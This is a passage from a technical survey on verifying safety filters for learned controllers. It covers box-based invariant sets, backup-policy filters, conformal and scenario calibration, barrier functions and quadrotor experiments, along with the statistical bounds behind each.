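A set that is invariant under one controller may be much smaller than the feasible set. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, instead compute a control-invariant set that is not tied to any controller. Their dynamics model is itself a neural network, and they apply the deletion procedure for the feasible set to boxes of states:

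1. Fill the constraint set with boxes.
2. For each box, search for a single action that takes every state in it to one of the remaining boxes. An optimiser chooses the action and bounds the network's output at the same time.
3. If there is no such action, split the box and try again. Delete any box that still fails at the minimum size.
4. Repeat from step 2 until a round deletes nothing.

The procedure must end because the number of boxes is finite, and the resulting set is either control-invariant or empty. Loose bounds and the requirement of one action per box can cause false rejections but not false acceptances, at least for the network model. If a predictive controller keeps its planned states in this set, it is recursively feasible for that model. The real system may behave differently. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a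 grid.

Boxes can also be the wrong shape. For the braking car, which cannot reverse, the procedure would delete every box, however small the boxes are. Any finite collection of boxes has one nearest the wall. A car at the edge of that box closest to the wall, moving at the box's top speed, leaves the collection at the next step even under full braking. If the car could reverse, small enough boxes would avoid this problem.

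### Certifying only a small base set

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* requires engineers to certify only a small *base set*, rather than a learned shape. The base set surrounds a resting point where a simple linear controller can hold the system. The filter simulates the trained backup policy and accepts a state if the policy reaches the base set from there in time without breaking a limit.

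The set of accepted states is control-invariant by construction. If the system follows the backup policy for one step from an accepted state, it needs less time to reach the base set, where the linear controller then keeps it. The next state is therefore also accepted. The proof holds for any network that represents the policy. A bad network makes the set smaller, but it cannot cause false acceptances as long as the simulation is exact. With a good network, the set can cover nearly the whole feasible set, as it did for the simulated vehicle at 5 m/s.

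The method also worked on a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables, which had to follow a vertical loop whose top lay above a 3-metre ceiling. All 10,000 test flights stayed below the ceiling. A filter with a hand-designed backup policy was equally safe, but its average position error was 1.34 metres, compared with 0.59 metres with the learned policy. The learned policy could recover from 84% of the relevant states and the hand-designed one from 60%. With the filter switched off after training, every flight crossed the ceiling, so the safety came from the filter rather than from what the controller had learned.

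The guarantee requires known, deterministic dynamics and a starting state inside the accepted set. It also assumes that the filter checks every moment of the simulated path, but in practice the filter checks only a finite number of them. Because the filter doesn't store the set's shape, it has to repeat the simulation at every control step. For the quadrotor, each decision took 0.62 milliseconds.

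### Why a variational autoencoder is harder to verify

Song and colleagues' theorem relies on $T^{-1}$ undoing $T$ exactly. The encoder of a variational autoencoder loses information, so encoding a state and decoding the result generally gives a different state.

Suppose a verifier proves that, for every code in a latent box, decoding the code, advancing the system one step and encoding the result gives another code in the box. The proof covers only the states that the decoder can produce. For example, the encoder may give the same code to a car 39 metres from the wall and one 41 metres away, both at 20 m/s, while the decoder returns 41 metres. The proof then covers the car at 41 metres, which can stop in time, but a safety filter based on the code would also accept the car at 39 metres, which cannot.

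A valid proof would have to cover every real state whose code lies in the box. These states rarely form a simple shape, and they may extend without limit. For example, an encoder that ignores the cart's position gives the same code to carts anywhere on or off the track, so no non-empty latent set can correspond only to states on the track.

Engineers can instead add a safety margin for the encoder's errors, but only if they can prove a bound on those errors over all relevant states. With camera images, a verifier can analyse only a learned world model, so the proof does not cover the real system. An invertible network would also need such a model, and it could not compress the images.

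## Statistical guarantees and how they weaken over time

Engineers who cannot prove that a learned set is invariant can still test it. Tests can show that failures are probably rare, but only under conditions like those tested.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each trial fails with the same unknown probability, independently of the others. If that probability is at least $\varepsilon$, the chance that $N$ trials all succeed is at most

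$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}.$$

This chance is at most $\delta$ if

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\delta = 0.001$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 6.908, so 691 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 1% with 99.9% confidence, and 6,908 support a rate below 0.1%. By comparison, raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% only doubles the number of trials.

The engineer has to fix the number of trials in advance. One failure in 691 trials supports only a failure rate below 1.3%, and a test that allows one failure needs 920 trials to support a rate below 1%. Trying several sets on the same trials also weakens the result, because one may pass by luck. Choosing among 20 candidate sets takes 991 trials without a failure instead of 691.

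### Steps and whole runs

A trial can be a single control step or a whole run. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of leaving its safe set at each step. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of leaving at least once is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

At ten steps per second, that is less than two minutes of driving.

Steps in a real run are not independent. If the failures cluster in a few runs, the risk per run may be far below 63%. Without knowing how the steps depend on each other, an engineer can only add up their risks, which gives a useless bound of 100%.

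Whole runs are therefore a better unit of testing than individual steps. A failed run counts as one failure no matter how its steps are related, so only the runs have to be independent. Testing whole runs takes no more data than testing steps. For runs of 1,000 steps, a 1% risk per run corresponds to about 0.001% per step, and a test for that per-step risk would need about 691,000 steps, the number in 691 runs.

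The result covers only runs of the tested length. If each 100-second run has a 1% risk and the runs are independent, an hour of driving (36 runs) has a risk of about 30%.

### Calibrating the threshold

Tests can also help choose the learned set. Suppose a network estimates a safety value $\hat V(x)$, which is positive for states it predicts are safe. The *scenario approach* treats each sampled state as a constraint on the set and looks for the lowest cut-off on $\hat V$ that excludes all, or all but a few, of the sampled states from which the backup policy fails.

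Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, draw $N$ random states from a candidate set, simulate the learned backup policy from each, and count the failures, $k$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the infeasible share of the set is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

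With no failures, the left side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, as in the zero-failure bound.

Allowing a few failures can enlarge the set considerably. In a simulation of three cars with nine state variables, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% increased the set's volume by 45%. The choice of cut-off need not invalidate the guarantee, because Lin and Bansal use $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which keeps the chance of a false guarantee to at most $10^{-10}$ even after a million attempts. If no trials fail, this value of $\beta$ requires only about five times as many trials as 99.9% confidence.

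Calibration cannot make up for a poor network. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no cut-off gave a set that was 99.99% safe until the network was retrained on simulated outcomes.

*Conformal calibration* corrects the network's estimate $\hat V$ using its errors on $n$ held-out states. Each error is the amount by which $\hat V$ overestimates the safety margin that the backup policy actually achieves. The correction $q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest error, and the filter accepts only states with $\hat V(x) > q$. With 99 states and $\alpha = 0.05$, $q$ is the 95th smallest error. If $q$ is 3 metres, the car needs a predicted margin of more than 3 metres. A new state's error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the other 99, so it exceeds $q$ at most 5% of the time.

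This correction uses outcomes and can limit false acceptances, whereas a density quantile limits false rejections. But the 5% limit is a share of all states drawn the same way as the calibration states, not of the accepted states alone. If the filter accepts only a tenth of these states, up to half of those accepted could be unsafe. Lin and Bansal avoid this problem by sampling inside the set.

The 5% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 states in each set, the true coverage varies from set to set around 95%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points, so 92% would not be unusual. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stronger guarantee that holds, with a chosen confidence, for the calibration set an engineer obtains.

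Several recent methods calibrate learned sets. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) corrects a learned value function with conformal prediction. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calibrates a learned dynamics model, checks whether the system is likely to stay within its limits for $K$ steps, and uses that check to train the policy. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) selects informative samples so that calibration needs fewer of them.

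The number of samples that conformal theory requires does not depend on the number of state variables, but the guarantee concerns only how often failures occur, not where. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set may contain most future samples and still differ greatly from the true reachable set.

### Two barriers in a latent space

Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use a variational autoencoder to find states in which a policy's safety is doubtful, and then retrain the policy with these states in mind. The longer version, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, describes the procedure in full:

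1. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains a policy from images for 100,000 episodes. Meanwhile, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the images.
2. The policy completes 1,000 runs. Each run gets a single label, safe or unsafe, so a limit can also concern something like the average speed over a run.
3. Two linear barrier functions, $B_j(z) = w_j^\top z + b_j$, each mark out a region of the latent space. The first region starts from the codes of the starting states and grows outwards. The second starts from almost the whole space and shrinks inwards.
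4. Codes inside the second region but outside the first are "tentatively unsafe". The algorithm decodes them and their close neighbours, finds the recorded runs that passed through the resulting states, and collects the starting states of those runs.
5. PPO trains for another 100,000 episodes from these starting states. New runs then give new barriers and bounds.

If the simulator allows it, an expert can instead start the agent in the decoded states. Either way, the regions describe what one policy does rather than the feasible set.

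The two test environments were Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation at a stated confidence of 99.9%, along with the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The last three rows show existing curriculum methods, which select or generate what the agent trains on next.

| Second training phase | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
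|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11–41% | 0.62 | 21–48% | 0.80 |
| States between the barriers | 9–18% | 0.94 | 10–15% | 0.96 |
| More PPO | 20–45% | 0.81 | 21–43% | 0.91 |
| PPO with extra random actions | 22–48% | 0.77 | 19–52% | 0.83 |
| PPO with noisy transitions | 12–51% | 0.74 | 12–51% | 0.62 |
| CoDE | 8–29% | 0.93 | 15–29% | 0.97 |
| Genetic curriculum | 14–45% | 0.90 | 6–24% | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 0.96 | 10–19% | 0.95 |

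The method achieved the lowest upper bound in both environments. More training alone helped much less, so the choice of starting states seems to matter. However, curriculum adversarial training came close, and the table reports averages over random seeds without their spread. An upper bound of 15% or 18% would still be too high for most physical systems.

The bounds themselves are doubtful, because the formula behind them does not hold as printed. For $k$ violations in $N$ runs and a barrier with $m$ parameters, it is

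$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{N}\left(k + m - 1 + \sqrt{2k \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta} + 2(m-1)\ln\tfrac{1}{\delta}}\right).$$

With one parameter and no violations, the formula gives $\varepsilon = 0$ even after a single run. In that case, the theorem it is supposed to follow from reduces to the zero-failure bound, which requires $\varepsilon$ to be about $\ln(1/\delta)/N$. The formula also omits the theorem's binomial coefficient, which can be very large when the barrier has many parameters. The printed bounds are therefore too optimistic, though the comparison between training methods may still be informative.

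An engineer who only wants the policy's failure rate can count failures directly. With 1,000 runs, this gives a 99.9% confidence interval at most about 11 percentage points wide, compared with 27 to 30 points for the barriers before retraining. The barriers are more useful for showing where to retrain.

The method also assumes that every starting state is safe and that the stricter region lies inside the looser one. The most important assumption is that test runs and deployment runs of the same policy come from the same distribution. Prashant and Easwaran call this assumption "trivial" in the longer version, but it often fails. Suppose a car never crashes on dry roads but crashes in 30% of runs in the rain. After 691 clean runs on dry roads, an engineer would conclude that the crash rate is below 1%. If one in five deployment runs is in the rain, the actual rate is 6%.

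Retraining can also break the assumption. The second phase deliberately starts from unusual states, so the final test must use the starting states of normal operation for its bound to apply to normal runs.

### Soft barriers on a learned model

Some methods use the generative model to predict the system's random behaviour instead of describing the safe set. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers*, train a model that predicts the average next state and the size of the random variation around it. A policy and a barrier function $B$ train on this model at the same time. The barrier has to satisfy four conditions:

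- $B$ is never negative.
- $B$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- $B$ is at most $\eta$ in every starting state.
- The expected value of $B$ does not rise from one step to the next.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most $\eta$. For example, if $B$ starts at 0.05 and its expected value never rises, it reaches 1 in at most 5% of runs. This bound does not weaken with time, because the last condition rules out a steady drift towards unsafe states.

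However, the bound applies to the learned model. It carries over to the real system only with infinite data covering the whole state space and a barrier that satisfies the conditions everywhere. For finite data, Wang and colleagues measure the largest difference between real and generated states, enlarge the unsafe region by that amount, and train a new barrier. As with world models, the sample used for this measurement can miss the largest error.

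The method was tested on four simulated systems. PPO-L and FOCOPS limit the expected cost of violations. The safe rates come from 500 simulations with random starting states, averaged over five training runs.

| System | State variables | Safe runs, soft barrier | Reported lower bound | Safe runs, PPO-L | Safe runs, FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random system | 2 | 99.9% | 97.6% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
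| Cart-pole | 4 | 100% | 86.6% | 89.3% | 84.2% |
| Rocket landing | 13 | 100% | 89.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Drone | 13 | 100% | 93.2% | 100% | 91% |

The policies were very safe, but the barriers add little evidence of that. For a given policy, 500 simulations without a failure support a failure rate below 1.4% with 99.9% confidence, while the barrier for the cart-pole allows a rate of up to 13.4%. The barrier's value also sometimes rose during a run, which Wang and colleagues attribute to model errors and gaps in the training samples. The method assumes smooth dynamics, so it does not cover robots that make and break contact with objects.

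### A quadrotor with a slung load

Cosner, Sadalski and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Modeling of Residuals for Real-Time Risk-Sensitive Safety*, keep a known model $F$ and learn only its errors. The real next state is $F(x,u) + d$, and a conditional variational autoencoder learns how the disturbance $d$ is distributed in each state. Their filter, ORIO, picks the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

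$$h\big(F(x,u) + \mu(x)\big) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma(x) \ge \alpha\, h(x).$$

The barrier function $h$ is positive inside the safe set. The autoencoder supplies the average disturbance $\mu$ and its covariance $\Sigma$, and $\lambda$ limits how sharply $h$ can curve. The covariance term makes the filter more conservative where the disturbance is less predictable.

If $M$ is the largest value of $h$, the probability of leaving the set within $K$ steps is at most

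$$1 - \frac{h(x_0)}{M}\,\alpha^K.$$

This bound weakens quickly. With $\alpha = 0.9975$ and 333 steps per second, the bound for a drone that starts in the safest possible state is 22% after 100 steps, 81% after two seconds and over 99.9% after ten seconds. The soft barrier avoids this decay because its expected value is not allowed to rise, whereas ORIO allows the expected safety margin to shrink at every step.

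In simulation, the drone flew 100 two-second trials with each of five filters. The theoretical bound was 82%.

| Disturbance model | Trials that left the set |
|---|---|
| None | 56% |
| Network that predicts only the average | 69% |
| Same average and covariance in every state | 0% |
| True distribution | 32% |
| Autoencoder (ORIO) | 11% |

ORIO left the set less often than the filter that knew the true distribution, possibly because its autoencoder overestimated the disturbance and made it more cautious. The filter that assumed the same disturbance everywhere was safest, but Cosner and colleagues found it more conservative.

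On a real quadrotor, the autoencoder learned from about two minutes of flight data. When the drone fell from about two metres without a load, ORIO and the average-only network behaved almost identically, and both kept it off the ground. With a 0.55-kilogram load hanging from the drone, the average-only network failed in some flights, while ORIO had no violations. The comparison averages 14 flights, and 14 flights without a violation show only that the failure rate is below about 20%, with 95% confidence.

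The theorem also does not quite cover these flights, because the load's pull depends on where the load has swung, which the drone's state does not include. One strong pull can therefore follow another. The model treats each disturbance as an independent draw given the drone's current state, so the autoencoder can represent a wide range of pulls but not their order.

### How a filter changes its own test conditions

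A safety filter changes which states the system visits. Suppose 1% of the calibration states lie near the learned boundary, and the network falsely accepts half of those but makes no errors elsewhere. The error rate is 0.5%. If driving faster earns more reward, a policy trained with the filter in place may learn to spend 20% of its time near the boundary. The error rate then rises to 10%, although the network has not changed.

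Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, observed a related problem in a simulated overtaking task with ten state variables. They trained five value functions and calibrated each on 10,000 states, one per run. The calibrated filter switched to the backup policy earlier than the filter that had collected the data, so the backup policy took over in states unlike those it was trained on.

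Without a filter, 46% of 50 test runs ended in a violation, compared with 2% to 22% for the five calibrated filters. The filter with the largest correction was the least safe, and a stricter calibration did not reliably reduce violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the small number of test runs and to the change in the states visited.

They solve this by freezing the calibrated filter and testing it again on whole runs from the deployment distribution. A filter that combined all five value functions failed in two of 50 runs, which gives 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 12%.

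Other road users can cause a further shift by reacting to the new controller. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore looks for a safety margin that stays valid after the other agents adapt to it.

Changing the policy also invalidates the old calibration. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) and *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) add a margin before each update to allow for the change in behaviour. This requires a bound on how much an update can worsen the errors, and larger updates need larger margins. After the update, calibration under the new policy gives a new threshold to replace the old one.

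*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) requires fresh data instead. Its sets contain states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The method uses one dataset to propose a larger set and an independent one to decide whether to accept it. The second dataset must not influence training, and each update needs a new one. The theory assumes that there are finitely many actions and that transition probabilities are linear in known features.

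Hashimoto and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on a car that has to build up momentum to leave a valley. With the filter, the number of runs without a violation rose from 9 of 30 to all 30 for both algorithms. The number of runs that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28 for one algorithm and fell from 23 to 20 for the other. Thirty runs without a violation support a failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. The confidence term was tuned by hand, so the experiment illustrates the filter but does not test the theorem.

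Recalibration can take longer than training. At 100 seconds per run, 691 runs take 19 hours. An engineer who wants 99.9% confidence that the 1% bound holds after every one of 100 updates needs 1,152 clean runs per update, or 133 days of driving in total. A simulator can be much faster, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

Limiting how far the policy can change may reduce this problem. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and limits the ratio of a behaviour's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If no run is more than twice as likely under the new policy, the failure rate can at most double. The limit has to apply to whole runs, because a ratio of 1.01 at each step can grow to about 21,000 over 1,000 steps.
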